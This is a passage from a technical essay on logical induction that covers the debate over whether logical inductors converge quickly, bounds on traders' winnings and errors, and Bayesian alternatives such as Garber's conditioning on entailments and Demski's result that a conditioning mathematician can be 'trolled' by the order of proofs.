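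Mennen compared the situation to a randomized algorithm that gives the right answer only slightly more than half the time. If its advantage over a coin toss is 2^(−100), a majority vote becomes reliable only after about 2^200 runs. Programmers can make each run faster, but 2^200 runs are still too many to complete. Likewise, he expected that an efficient approximation to logical induction could compute each day's prices quickly but could not get through enough days for the prices to become accurate.

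Mennen's proof applies to every method whose daily probabilities are computable and become coherent in the limit, not just to those that meet the market criterion. It rules out a general guarantee that prices will settle quickly, but prices for the sentences a user cares about might still do so. Similarly, no program can compute an upper bound on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem, yet plenty of theorems have short proofs. Mennen's pessimism about efficient approximations therefore goes beyond what he proved.

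### Asymptotic results elsewhere

Kosoy's first response to the essay was that complaints about asymptotic results apply to half of theoretical computer science. She read the 2016 paper as an existence proof, which shows that some method has certain desirable long-run properties but is not meant to be practical. She gave the example of machine learning, where statistical theory guarantees that a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data will do well in the long run, provided the set of hypotheses is not too flexible. For neural networks, finding that hypothesis exactly is computationally intractable, so practitioners use gradient descent instead, which works although nobody has fully explained why. She suggested that logical induction may also have efficient variants that nobody has found yet.

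Mennen found logical induction more worrying than her examples. An asymptotic result encourages practitioners when methods with that asymptotic property also tend to perform well in finite time. If computer scientists had proved that a problem has no polynomial-time solution, finding an exponential-time algorithm would not persuade anyone that the problem is easy in practice. He thought logical induction was similar, except that the obstacle is computability instead of speed.

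Kosoy's comparison with statistical theory is also weak on the point she needs it to support. Statistical theory has formulas for how much data is enough to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence, but no such formula can exist for how long a price takes to settle. Another of her examples is a closer parallel. In a classic paper, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that the forecasts of two Bayesians who agree on which events are possible will eventually merge, but they did not analyse how quickly. Kosoy noted that the paper had been cited more than 500 times, and that one paper can cover only so much.

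Kosoy also argued that convergence should not be uniform. If two hypotheses make identical predictions until day one million, no method can tell them apart earlier. Bayesian reasoners take longer to accept a hypothesis that started with a low probability, and people take longer to notice a complex pattern than a simple one. These points explain why some patterns must take longer to notice than others, but they do not answer the complaint about the criterion, because by the theorem on replaced prices, a logical inductor may take a billion days to notice even the simplest pattern.

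In reply to the comparison with listing the rationals, she said that it is trivial to prove that the list eventually comes close to a root, while it took real work to prove that a computable market can resist every efficient trader. She also found the list contrived in a way that the market's construction is not, though she called this a subjective judgement.

Rob and Kosoy were partly discussing different things. Rob's essay criticized the 2016 paper's informal arguments that its definitions are promising. Kosoy said she skipped such arguments and went straight to the equations, and that she cared more about forecasting than formal logic. Rob thought the lack of information about speed was, if anything, a bigger problem for forecasting.

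### Why no single bound can cover all traders

Another commenter agreed that the criterion guarantees only pointwise convergence, but thought this was already a lot and that nobody could reasonably ask for more. A single efficient trader can bet on coherence among a growing set of sentences, search for proofs in many different ways and test many statistical patterns. Once that trader can't exploit the market, the prices are good in all these respects at the same time.

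The commenter then considered how to formulate a uniform guarantee. A natural version is that for every ε there is a day after which no efficient trader can multiply its wealth by more than 1 + ε. No computable market can satisfy this, because a trader's program may have facts built in that are hard to compute.

Suppose the guarantee held with ε = 1/100 from day t on. Choose a calculation so long that the market will not have its result until long after day t, and consider the 1,000 sentences that name its possible last three digits. If the market has no basis for pricing any of them above the others, it will price each at about a tenth of a cent. For each ending there is a trader that buys the corresponding sentence, and one of these traders has the right ending. For one dollar it gets about 1,000 shares, which are worth about $1,000 when the deductive process publishes the answer. This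 trader is very fast because its program contains the digits and does not have to calculate them. With more digits, the return can be arbitrarily large. The appeal to symmetry is informal, but the commenter offered to construct such a sentence rigorously by self-reference.

He therefore objected to treating every trader's profit as evidence of a mistake. The lucky trader makes a thousandfold profit from prices that were as good as anyone could have set. He suggested that a reasonable alternative is to limit each trader's total gain without specifying when the gain occurs. LIA has limits of this kind.

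Rob took the impossibility of a uniform bound as evidence against the framework. The paper had introduced both the class of efficient traders and the aim of resisting all of them, so neither was an established notion whose limitations everyone has to accept. He thought that if these definitions permit only a weak result and rule out the most obvious improvement, they probably describe the problem at the wrong level of detail.

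The argument from built-in facts is sound, but it rules out only protection against every efficient trader by a single date. A user could ask for less, such as a stated day by which the market resists every trader whose program is shorter than 1,000 bits. There are only finitely many such programs. So for any logical inductor whose traders come from this list, such a day exists for each fixed limit on losses and each margin of error in the patterns they detect, but the criterion does not help the user find it.

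### What each side conceded

Kosoy agreed with Rob that resistance to every efficient trader is too weak a property by itself. She saw it as a necessary step towards stronger results and expected the construction behind it to have better properties than those already proved. She stated one such property, a limit on a gambler's total winnings, and Rob said he would think about it.

The commenter who had argued against uniform bounds agreed with the essay that it is confusing to compare the market's traders with the ensemble methods of machine learning. Although he used logical induction in his own research, he also agreed that a practical algorithm was unlikely to look much like it, because finding the right prices is very hard when all one knows about the traders' formulas is that they are continuous.

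Rob agreed that combining traders might lead to good practical algorithms, and he was not necessarily pessimistic about a faster LIA with a well-chosen order. But he would have been just as hopeful without the theorems, and he expected any success to come from features the criterion does not cover. He could imagine using the criterion as a sanity check, though possibly a misleading one, because a method might have to violate it to perform well in the time available.

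## How many mistakes the algorithm can make

The criterion allows a trader to win any finite amount from bad prices, so it doesn't limit how bad the early prices can be. LIA is stricter because its construction caps each trader's total winnings, and anyone who knows a trader's place on the list can calculate the cap in advance. This partly answers the objection, because a market that kept making the same kind of mistake would let some trader exceed its cap.

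### The cap on a trader's winnings

The cap follows from the proof by Garrabrant and colleagues that LIA works. The trading firm gains less than $1 in total, and the copies of all the traders together lose at most $2 after weighting. If the copy of trader k with budget b, which has weight 2^(−k−b), is X dollars ahead in some plausible world, then 2^(−k−b) × X − 2 is less than 1. Therefore

X < 3 × 2^(k+b).

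For trader 20 with a budget of $1, the cap is 3 × 2^21, or $6,291,456. It applies on every day, not only in the limit. The cap is halved if the trader's possible losses never reach $1, because all its copies then place the same orders and together have twice the weight of the copy with the smallest budget.

In the 2017 forum discussion, Kosoy stated a bound of the same form for a more general kind of forecaster. Gambler k has weight ξ(k), each budget c has weight ζ(c), and each set of weights adds up to 1. If gambler k's possible losses up to day m stay below b, then its possible gains up to day m are at most

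(sum of c × ζ(c) over all c) / (ξ(k) × sum of ζ(c) over all c > b).

The numerator is the most that all the gamblers together can lose, and the denominator is the combined weight of gambler k's copies with budgets above b. With LIA's weights, the formula gives 2 × 2^(k+b). The factor is 2 instead of 3 because Kosoy's forecaster doesn't have to be computable, so it can use an exact fixed point and doesn't need LIA's small daily allowance. She described the result as something like a bound on the number of mistakes rather than on the time of convergence.

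### From dollars to errors

To turn the cap into a limit on errors, we need a trader that profits from each error. Suppose a fast program can write out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ..., and count an error whenever φ_n costs 90 cents or less on day n. The patient trader described earlier buys one share of an underpriced theorem at a time and waits for its proof before buying another. Each share bought at one of these errors earns at least 10 cents once the deductive process publishes the theorem. If this is trader 20, it reaches its cap after about 63 million purchases, so LIA can make at most about 63 million errors that this trader is free to bet on.

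A trader that bets more of its money gives a much lower limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose it starts with $1 and, whenever it has no shares waiting for a proof, buys as many shares of the next underpriced theorem as it has dollars. Each purchase costs at most 90% of its money, so its possible losses stay below $1. When the proof appears, its money has grown by at least 10%. After m purchases have paid out, it has at least 1.1^m dollars. If this trader is number 20, 1.1^165 dollars is more than the cap allows, so LIA can make at most 164 mistakes while the trader has no shares waiting for a proof.

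Reinvesting works only if every purchase eventually pays off. If the sentences are true only most of the time, the trader has to bet a smaller fraction of its money, and the algorithm can make more mistakes.

### Ordering the traders by simplicity

The number 20 is convenient for arithmetic but unrealistically small. Suppose a trader's description, including its time limit, takes 1,000 bits, which is 125 characters or about two lines of text. If the list puts all shorter descriptions first, this trader's number k is around 2^1000, or 10^301. Its weight is then about 2^(−k), and even the bold strategy allows about 10^302 errors.

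Kosoy's weights of 2^(−L) for an L-bit description give a much lower cap. They add up to at most 1 provided that no description is the beginning of a longer one, so the rest of the argument is unchanged. The cap for a 1,000-bit trader becomes 3 × 2^1001 dollars. This is still enormous, but a trader that reinvests would exceed it after about 7,300 errors. Each additional bit in the description adds only about seven errors to that number.

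Most of this improvement comes from replacing weights that shrink too fast. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, gives gambler k a weight of 1/(k+1)². The similar weights 1/(k(k+1)) add up to 1, so LIA could use them with the same constants as before. They do nearly as well as weights based on length if the list runs from short descriptions to long ones:

| Weight of a 1,000-bit trader | Cap in dollars | Most errors, one share at a time | Most errors, reinvesting |
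|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(−k), with k near 2^1000 | a number with about 3 × 10^300 digits | about as many digits | 8 × 10^301 |
| 1/(k(k+1)), with k near 2^1000 | 7 × 10^602 | 7 × 10^603 | 14,600 |
| 2^(−L), with L = 1,000 | 6 × 10^301 | 6 × 10^302 | 7,300 |

The order of the traders also matters because the firm ignores trader k until day k, and the table includes only the errors LIA makes after the trader joins. If one trader joins each day, a 1,000-bit trader of any weight may join as late as day 10^301, which is far too late. A programmer could instead admit all traders with descriptions of up to L bits on day L, but the firm would then have to run about 10^301 programs on day 1,000, far more than any computer could.

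Users who know which patterns matter can avoid this problem by putting a few suitable traders at the front of the list. This has little effect on the other traders, because it shrinks their weights only by a constant factor. But favoring simple traders in general does not distinguish the useful ones from others of the same length.

It may be possible to avoid running every program. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) constructs an efficient counterpart to Solomonoff's method. Under an assumption from complexity theory, the algorithm predicts any sequence that a randomized program can generate efficiently. However, it extrapolates sequences of symbols, while a logical inductor also has to assign probabilities to sentences that the deductive process may not prove or disprove until much later, if ever.

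### Errors without dates

A limit of 164 errors does not specify when they happen. They could fall on the first 164 days after the trader joins, or a thousand years apart. The limit is still useful if proofs arrive quickly. Suppose the deductive process publishes each φ_n by day n+1 and the trader can check this at once. The trader's money is then free every day, so the market makes at most 164 errors on the first million sentences after the trader joins. If publication can take up to 30 days, the market can make up to 29 more errors while each purchase ties up the trader's money, so the total is at most 30 × 164, or 4,920.

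When proofs arrive slowly, the limit of 164 purchases rules out very little. In the earlier market where the process publishes φ_n only on day 2^n, a patient trader that buys on day 65,536 cannot buy again until day 2^65536. LIA could misprice every sentence in the sequence in the meantime without the trader buying again, so the limit does not rule out any series of errors within a user's lifetime.

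A larger budget doesn't help. The trader needs $90 to buy 100 shares at 90 cents each. For trader 20, that budget raises the cap to 3 × 2^110, or about 4 × 10^33 dollars, while the shares earn only $10 in profit. The most interesting guarantee about logical inductors is that they learn to price theorems correctly long before the proofs appear, and the cap is least informative about how soon they learn to do this.

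The distinction between counting and dating errors also explains how LIA can have a computable limit on the number of errors even though no program can compute how long a price takes to settle. Suppose the sequence repeats a single theorem φ forever. Once a trader can check that the process has published φ, it can buy φ every day without risk. If the trader is a reinvesting one with number 20, φ can cost 90 cents or less on at most 164 days from then on. But φ can't be published until it is proved, and no program can calculate a limit on the length of a proof from the theorem alone.

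In online learning, a branch of machine learning, a program makes a prediction, sees the answer, and then makes the next prediction. Researchers usually measure its regret, the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best expert in some fixed group. If there are N experts and each loses between 0 and 1 per round, a standard method keeps the regret after n rounds below √(n × ln N / 2). With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 152, or 0.015 per round. The formula doesn't show when individual errors will happen either, but a user can calculate in advance how close the average loss will be to the best expert's by round 10,000. This is possible because each answer arrives before the next prediction.

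Kosoy expected a similar result for her own forecasters. In the forum discussion, she guessed that one could limit the total gap between a forecaster's probability for the next observation and the range that a correct model allows. The limit would depend on the weight of the relevant gambler. She had no proof and knew of nobody who had stated such a result precisely.

Her comparison with structural risk minimization also applies to her bound, since a gambler with a tiny weight can win many bets before the forecaster catches up. I think the comparison is right about the harm a bad ordering does, but it leaves out a difference in the data. Structural risk minimization usually assumes that examples are independent draws from a single source, so performance on a large sample is evidence about the next example. The theorems in a sequence are not random draws, and a market can price the first million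 correctly without learning the pattern behind the rest.

### Trading speed for strength

A guarantee about "day 1,000" also depends on how much work the traders can do in a day. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, a post by one of the researchers behind the 2016 paper, shows how to convert extra days into resistance to stronger traders. Start with an ordinary logical inductor and keep only its prices on days 2^(2^n):

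| Day of the thinned market | Day of the original market |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 |

The post's theorem is that these prices form an exponential-time logical inductor, meaning that no trader whose running time grows at most exponentially can exploit them. The deductive process has to skip the same days, so on day 5 the thinned market has everything the original process published in its first 4.3 billion days.

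The proof turns an exponential-time trader into a polynomial-time one. On day n of the thinned market, the exponential-time trader takes at most c × 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c. On day N = 2^(2^n) of the original market, a polynomial-time trader can take any fixed power of N steps. Since 2^n eventually outgrows n^c, this is enough steps to run the exponential-time strategy. The new trader runs it on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and makes no trades in between. If the exponential-time trader exploited the thinned market, the new trader would exploit the original one, which is impossible.

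The same argument works for other pairs of time limits. If the prices are guaranteed only against exploitation by traders that use at most n² steps on day n, then no polynomial-time trader can exploit the prices on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An inductor designed for weaker traders can therefore contain a stronger inductor, but the stronger one is much slower, since its day k is the original's day 2^k. Comparing two inductors by day number is misleading unless we also know how long each takes to compute a day's prices and how much computation its traders may use.

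The converse of the theorem is false. A market can have the prices of an exponential-time logical inductor on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and arbitrary prices on every other day. Its prices may then never converge, so it need not be a logical inductor.

### Forecasting with incomplete models

Kosoy's 2017 paper applies the market construction to ordinary forecasting, where a forecaster sees the start of a sequence of observations and predicts the rest. Bayesian forecasting works well if one of the hypotheses completely describes the true source of the observations. Having such a hypothesis is often unrealistic, because the forecaster then has to be more complex than the environment it predicts. Kosoy instead uses incomplete models, which describe only some features of the environment.

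For example, suppose the observations are pairs of bits in which the second bit always repeats the first. The first bits may follow no pattern that the forecaster could learn. An incomplete model can state that the second bit copies the first without assigning any probability to the first. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over sequences, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Another of her models covers observations with three possible values and requires only that each value have a probability of at least 10%. This describes any process seen through a sensor that outputs a random reading 30% of the time.

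For each incomplete model, Kosoy constructs gamblers that expect to profit if the model is correct and the forecasts violate it. She then chooses forecasts that prevent the combined gamblers from profiting, much as LIA does with its trading firm. Her main theorem covers any list of incomplete models numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. With probability 1, the forecasts approach every correct model on the list, and there may be several. In the example, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that each second bit will repeat the first, even while the first bits remain unpredictable.

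*New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents this as evidence that logical induction methods are useful for predicting sequences unrelated to logic. The paper does not analyse how much computation the forecaster needs, and its main theorem describes a limit but gives no rate of convergence.

One of the supporting theorems comes closer to counting errors. It covers a strategy whose expected profit is always at least some fixed fraction of the amount at stake. The gambler uses the strategy only when the possible outcomes of its earlier bets differ by at most one unit of money, which limits its risk. Kosoy proves that, with probability 1, the strategy's expected profits against the forecasts add up to a finite total over all days, but the theorem gives no value for that total and no date by which most of it has accumulated.

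### Running time and later results

A good bound on errors would be of little use if nobody could compute the prices. The informal note *on the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers* compares the method with Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference is fast for a modest number of hypotheses that are each easy to compute, but finding the right forecast for a similar number of gamblers seems intractable because it requires a fixed point. Many fixed-point problems are as hard as any in PPAD, a class that includes problems with no known fast general method.

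The note also describes a large class of gamblers for which the problem may be easy. If a gambler's demand is the downhill slope of a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the prices, the gambler can't profit at the prices where that function is lowest. A weighted sum of such functions is also convex, so a forecaster can handle many of these gamblers at once by finding the lowest point of the sum. Standard optimization methods do this efficiently.

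The toy market with one sentence is an example. Trader 1 demanded 0.9 − p shares, which is the downhill slope of (p − 0.9)²/2, and trader 2's demand has the same form with 0.3. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, the weighted sum of the two functions is lowest at p = 0.7, the price we found before. The trader that bets that φ and "not not φ" will cost the same is also in this class, with the function (p − q)²/2 for prices p and q. According to the note, gamblers for incomplete models probably belong to it too, once their functions are smoothed. A practical version restricted to such gamblers could avoid LIA's exhaustive search for prices, but it would give up resistance to efficient traders outside the class.

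Other writers have continued to describe the lack of rates as an open problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) credits logical inductors with many desirable properties but notes that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks, and no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do. Levine's 2026 survey for mathematicians still states the criterion in its original form, which has no condition on speed.

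A brief literature search in October 2026 found no later theorem on how quickly a logical inductor's prices become accurate. The closest result it found was in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which proves regret bounds for a program that repeatedly chooses actions using models that leave some probabilities unspecified, as Kosoy's incomplete models do. The program receives an observation after each action, so these bounds do not apply when feedback comes only after a long and unpredictable wait for a proof.

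## The Bayesian alternative: conditioning on each new theorem

LIA has no explicit rule for updating on a published theorem. Several philosophers and logicians have proposed updating on theorems by conditioning, the rule Bayesian statistics uses for observations. On learning ψ, a reasoner replaces her probability for φ with the old P(φ and ψ) divided by the old P(ψ). To apply this to theorems, she treats an unproved logical relation as an ordinary proposition, gives it a probability between 0 and 1, and conditions on it when someone proves it.

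### Conditioning on an implication

Suppose φ and ψ are unsettled sentences, and the reasoner gives each a probability of 1/2 and treats them as independent. She then learns that φ implies ψ.

| World | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| φ true, ψ true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| φ true, ψ false | 1/4 | 0 |
| φ false, ψ true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| φ false, ψ false | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The proof removes the second row, and the other three keep their proportions. The probability of φ falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because φ now has a consequence that might be false. The probability of ψ rises to 2/3, because ψ is now known to be true if φ is.

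The main argument for these exact numbers is another betting argument, which Pettigrew credits to the philosopher David Lewis. Suppose the reasoner will find out tomorrow whether the implication is true, and plans to leave φ at 1/2 if it is. A bookmaker makes two purchases from her today, both at prices she considers fair:

- For 33⅓ cents he buys a ticket on φ that counts only if the implication is true. It pays $1 if φ is true as well, and she refunds the price if the implication is false.
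- For about 4.2 cents he buys one sixth of a ticket that pays $1 if the implication is false.

If the implication is false, he gets his refund on the first ticket and makes 12.5 cents on the second. If it is true, the second ticket is worthless, but the first is now a plain ticket on φ. He sells it back to her for 50 cents and is again 12.5 cents ahead. He could not do this if she planned to move her probability for φ to 1/3. The argument is the same for theorems as for observations, provided she counts worlds where the implication fails as possible.

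### Mercury's orbit and the problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science came to this proposal through a puzzle about physics. In 1915 Albert Einstein supported general relativity, his new theory of gravity, by showing that it explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence e supports a hypothesis h if P(h given e) is greater than P(h). But a reasoner who already knows e has P(e) = 1, so P(h given e) equals P(h) and e doesn't support h. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour concluded that, on this account, old evidence can never support a new theory, which he considered absurd. Nicolaus Copernicus and Isaac Newton had also relied on old observations to support their theories.

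In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber traced the puzzle to the assumption of logical omniscience. In 1915, Einstein became more confident in his equations when he learned that they entailed the shift in Mercury's orbit, which was already known. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen the entailment as soon as she wrote down the equations, so her initial confidence would already have reflected it.

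Garber had a more general reason for wanting a Bayesian account of such discoveries. Under standard theory, a rational person can be ignorant of how many volumes the Library of Congress holds but not of the smallest prime above one million. Garber found this difference absurd. It disappears if a reasoner can condition on both kinds of fact.

He also considered a rival rule, suggested by I. J. Good. When a reasoner learns that h entails e, she raises P(e given h) to 1 and then makes whatever other changes restore coherence. This rule does not determine whether h should become more or less probable, since she can restore coherence either way. It also fails in Einstein's case, because someone who is certain of e already has P(e given h) = 1, so the rule requires no change.

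### Entailment as a separate sentence

The implication in the table above rules out only the case where φ is true and ψ is false. That is too weak for Einstein's case, because anyone certain of the shift in Mercury's orbit is already certain that relativity implies it in this sense. Garber therefore adds a new sentence, "h entails e", for each entailment and treats it as a unit with no internal structure. Coherence then leaves its probability open, just as it does for a sentence about the weather.

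Garber can do this because he requires probabilities only for the sentences that matter to a scientist's current problem, not for everything she might ever say. He compares the Bayesian method to a pocket calculator into which she enters those sentences. The possible worlds are then the different ways of assigning true or false to them. She can understand "entails" in the full mathematical sense, but the calculator doesn't analyse it.

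To make the new sentences behave somewhat like entailments, he requires that

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

Someone who is sure of A and of "A entails B" must be sure of B. Garber proves that this requirement still allows nearly all entailment sentences to have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. But the requirement is weak because, as he acknowledges, it would also hold if "A entails B" meant "A and B".

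One of his numerical examples shows how old evidence can help. The scientist is certain of e, and her other probabilities are as follows:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

She starts with a probability of 0.4 for h. When she proves that h entails e, only the left column remains, and the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. She was already certain of the evidence, so the whole increase comes from the proof.

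### Whether the proof should raise confidence

Garber proves that such an increase is possible for almost any starting probabilities for h and for the entailment. But his method also allows assignments in which the proof lowers the probability of h or leaves it unchanged. The probability of h rises exactly when the scientist thought the entailment more likely if h is true than if h is false. In the example, she gave it 75% if h is true and about 17% if h is false. Garber would not expect this pattern for a hypothesis in biology and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and he could not find an informative general condition under which it should hold.

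Eells says that Garber leaves this part of the argument undeveloped. A full defence has to allow for uncertainty about logic, identify the logical relation that the scientist discovers, and show that discovering it ought to raise her confidence. Garber concentrates on the first task and Richard Jeffrey, another defender of the Bayesian account, on the third. Eells accepts their general strategy but considers both versions inadequate as they stand. He does not object to Garber leaving "entails" open to interpretation, because different scientific cases may involve different relations.

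Eells also rejects Garber's explanation of why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for relativity today, when it no longer changes anyone's mind. Garber suggests that the orbit would raise our confidence in relativity if we had not already known about it. Eells replies that there may be no fact about what someone would have believed without knowing a piece of evidence. For example, if knowing it once saved her life, she would otherwise be dead. He prefers to say that something is evidence for a theory if learning it once raised the person's confidence in the theory. In the case of old evidence, her confidence rose when she learned the logical relation between the theory and the evidence.

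Glymour knew of Garber's proposal before publishing his own book, and agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters. But he thought the interesting question was what kind of connection counts, and that probabilities do little to answer it. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, extended Garber's approach to theories that explain the old evidence without strictly entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or insufficiently motivated.

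Garber's result matters for logical uncertainty in general, even if no historical case fits it exactly. It shows that a reasoner can be uncertain about an entailment, obey the laws of probability over her chosen sentences, and learn the entailment by conditioning, but it does not determine which starting probabilities she should choose.

### Learning without a sentence to condition on

Conditioning requires the reasoner to already have a probability for what she learns. Pettigrew points out that she may not have one. For example, she may have opinions about A, B and C without realizing that C is the sentence "A or B". For her there are eight possible worlds, one for each combination of true and false. When she notices how C is built, four of them become impossible, but she had no sentence beforehand that expressed this discovery.

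For such cases Pettigrew uses a more general rule called superconditioning. The reasoner finds weights for the possible worlds that reproduce her existing probabilities, removes the worlds she has ruled out, and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose that she knows how C is built and gives A, B and "A or B" the probabilities 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4. The weights have to be these:

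| World | Weight before | Weight after ruling out "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

If she then learns that A and B are not both true, her new probabilities are 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. Pettigrew shows that both betting and accuracy arguments support this rule.

The weights are not always unique. If the reasoner in our first example had given φ and ψ a probability of 1/2 each but had no opinion about how they were related, many sets of weights would fit. On learning that φ implies ψ, she could move the probability of φ to any value from 0 to 1/2. The answer of 1/3 came from assuming that the sentences were independent.

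Pettigrew also addresses the worry that a theory which permits logical ignorance permits laziness. He uses a theorem, usually credited to Good, that a reasoner who will condition on free information should expect her later decisions to be at least as good as they would be without it. Suppose she will win $10 for correctly stating whether a remote digit of π is odd or even. If she guesses, her expected winnings are $5, and if she calculates the digit first, she will win $10. She should therefore do the calculation if she values the time and effort it takes at less than $5. On this account, missing an easy inference can be irrational because making it would have taken so little effort. A being that could reason without time or effort would still be required to be logically omniscient.

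Pettigrew does not explain how a finite reasoner works out which worlds to rule out, or where her starting probabilities come from. He assumes that some process rules worlds out and asks how she should change her probabilities in response.

### Demski's prior over complete theories

A prior is the probability assignment a Bayesian starts with. Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), defines one that covers all the sentences of a formal language at once. It comes from a random procedure that builds a complete theory one sentence at a time:

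1. Draw a sentence at random, giving a sentence of L symbols a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so that short sentences are more likely.
2. Add it to the theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there or follows from them.
3. Repeat without end.

If the procedure draws "φ implies ψ" and later "not ψ", it will reject φ from then on. It eventually settles every sentence as true or false, and P(φ) is the probability that it settles φ as true. If the procedure starts from the axioms of PA, P is coherent for PA. Short sentences that PA does not refute keep a substantial probability because the procedure may draw them early.

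No program can test whether an arbitrary sentence contradicts a theory, so no program can run this procedure exactly. A program can approximate it by looking only for contradictions that can be proved in at most n symbols. As n grows, the program finds more contradictions and its probabilities approach Demski's. A modified procedure, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits partly to Demski, draws random programs instead of random sentences. It also has a computable approximation.

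When the program behind these approximations finds a new contradiction between two sentences, it reruns the random procedure with a stricter test rather than conditioning. A Bayesian would keep the original probabilities and remove the worlds in which both sentences are true. To do that for theorems, she needs a computable prior that leaves some theorems uncertain.

Huttegger, Walsh, Zaffora Blando and Lopez-Wild study Bayesian reasoners whose probabilities a computer can calculate. No computable prior gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, so such a reasoner must start out less than certain of some theorems and learn them later.

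A prior that allows this is easy to construct. For example, the reasoner could imagine tossing a fair coin to decide whether each sentence is true, for every sentence that is not built from others with "and", "or", "not" or "if". A program can compute the resulting probabilities, and they obey the laws of probability for those four words. This prior includes no facts about arithmetic, so she has to learn them all by conditioning on published theorems.

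### Moving beliefs with true theorems

Conditioning on theorems has a serious technical problem, which Demski described in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. Someone who chooses the order in which the reasoner sees proofs, whom Demski calls a troll, can push her confidence in an unsettled sentence as low or as high as he likes without telling her anything false.

With the coin-toss prior, the troll can move the probability of an undecidable sentence x in either direction by proving theorems that have no bearing on whether x is true. Suppose x starts at 1/2. The troll first proves "x implies 1+1=2", which is a theorem because 1+1=2 is. The reasoner has not yet seen a proof of 1+1=2 and gives it probability 1/2, so x falls to 1/3, as in our first example. The troll then proves "x implies 1+2=3", "x implies 1+3=4" and so on. Each theorem halves the odds of x, so after ten of them the odds are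 1 to 1,024. He can then prove twenty theorems of the form "not x implies 2+1=3", with a new equation each time. Each doubles the odds, which end at 1,024 to 1.

A better prior would be certain of simple sums from the start. But by a theorem that Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, no computable prior can escape the problem this way. The theorem makes four assumptions about the prior P and the target sentence x:

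- A program can compute P.
- P obeys the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not".
- P gives no theorem of PA probability 0.
- P(x) is strictly between 0 and 1.

The troll then proceeds as follows:

1. He finds a theorem t such that P(t given x) is at most 1/2. Some such theorem must exist. If every theorem had more than 1/2, every refutable sentence would have less than 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible by the argument about the sorter.
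2. He proves "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is.
3. The reasoner conditions on it and removes the worlds in which x is true and t is false. These made up at least half of the probability of x, and she removes no worlds in which x is false. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half.
4. Her new probabilities still satisfy the first three assumptions, so he can find another theorem and repeat the process.
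5. To raise x, he does the same with "not x" in place of x.

If P also gives positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute, the probability of an undecidable x never reaches 0 or 1, and the troll can keep it moving up and down forever. Demski's main theorem covers a reasoner who conditions on the fact that a theorem is provable instead of on the theorem itself. The requirements on x are slightly different, but the troll still succeeds.

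A milder version of this effect occurs in real mathematics. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Demski notes that learning this may lower someone's confidence in the axiom, which seems reasonable because the consequence is surprising in a way that bears on the axiom. The troll's theorems have the same form, but their consequences would be true whatever x was.

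The troll has to withhold t itself. In the coin-toss example, learning that 1+1=2 cancels the effect of "x implies 1+1=2", and the odds of x double, back to their earlier value. But eventually publishing every theorem does not solve the problem, because infinitely many other theorems remain unpublished on any day. Demski shows that a troll can insert extra theorems into any sequence of published theorems and keep some sentence's probability from ever settling.

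The argument also applies to sentences that PA will later prove or refute, so it matters even if one doesn't care what a reasoner believes about undecidable sentences. The troll can make the reasoner almost certain of a false conjecture shortly before its refutation appears. Demski worried less about a malicious troll than about mathematicians who might accidentally mislead themselves by their choice of what to prove next.

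### Taking the source into account

The reasoner may be going wrong by conditioning on "x implies t" as though she had asked whether it was true, instead of conditioning on the fact that somebody chose to prove it to her. Demski reports a comparison with watching someone take balls out of a ball pit. Ten blue balls are good evidence that most of the balls are blue if the person picks at random, but not if he is deliberately picking blue ones. Similarly, a reasoner who expected the troll to produce implications against x would have no reason to change her mind when he did.

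Demski did not know how to model this. His follow-up post, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, suggests that trolling is fairly easy and that some apparent ways around it fail. Instead of theorems that halve the odds, a troll with little computing power can use weaker ones. If each lowers the odds by only 1%, 69 are enough to halve them. Demski had also hoped that a reasoner might resist every troll that has no more computing power than she does, but he thought such a result unlikely.

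He had wanted to keep conditioning because he thought a reasoner who changed her mind about mathematics in any other way would want to rewrite herself, since before seeing a proof she would judge conditioning to be the best response to it. This argument suggested that a reasoner had to be vulnerable to trolls to be consistent over time. But in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he called his specific model of a limited reasoner highly questionable and withdrew some of the assumptions behind it.

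### Eisenstat's prior

In January 2018, *An Untrollable Mathematician* presented Sam Eisenstat's solution, a computable prior that is updated by conditioning on theorems, resists trolls and converges. Eisenstat starts with a simplified version of Demski's random procedure and changes what the random sequence represents.

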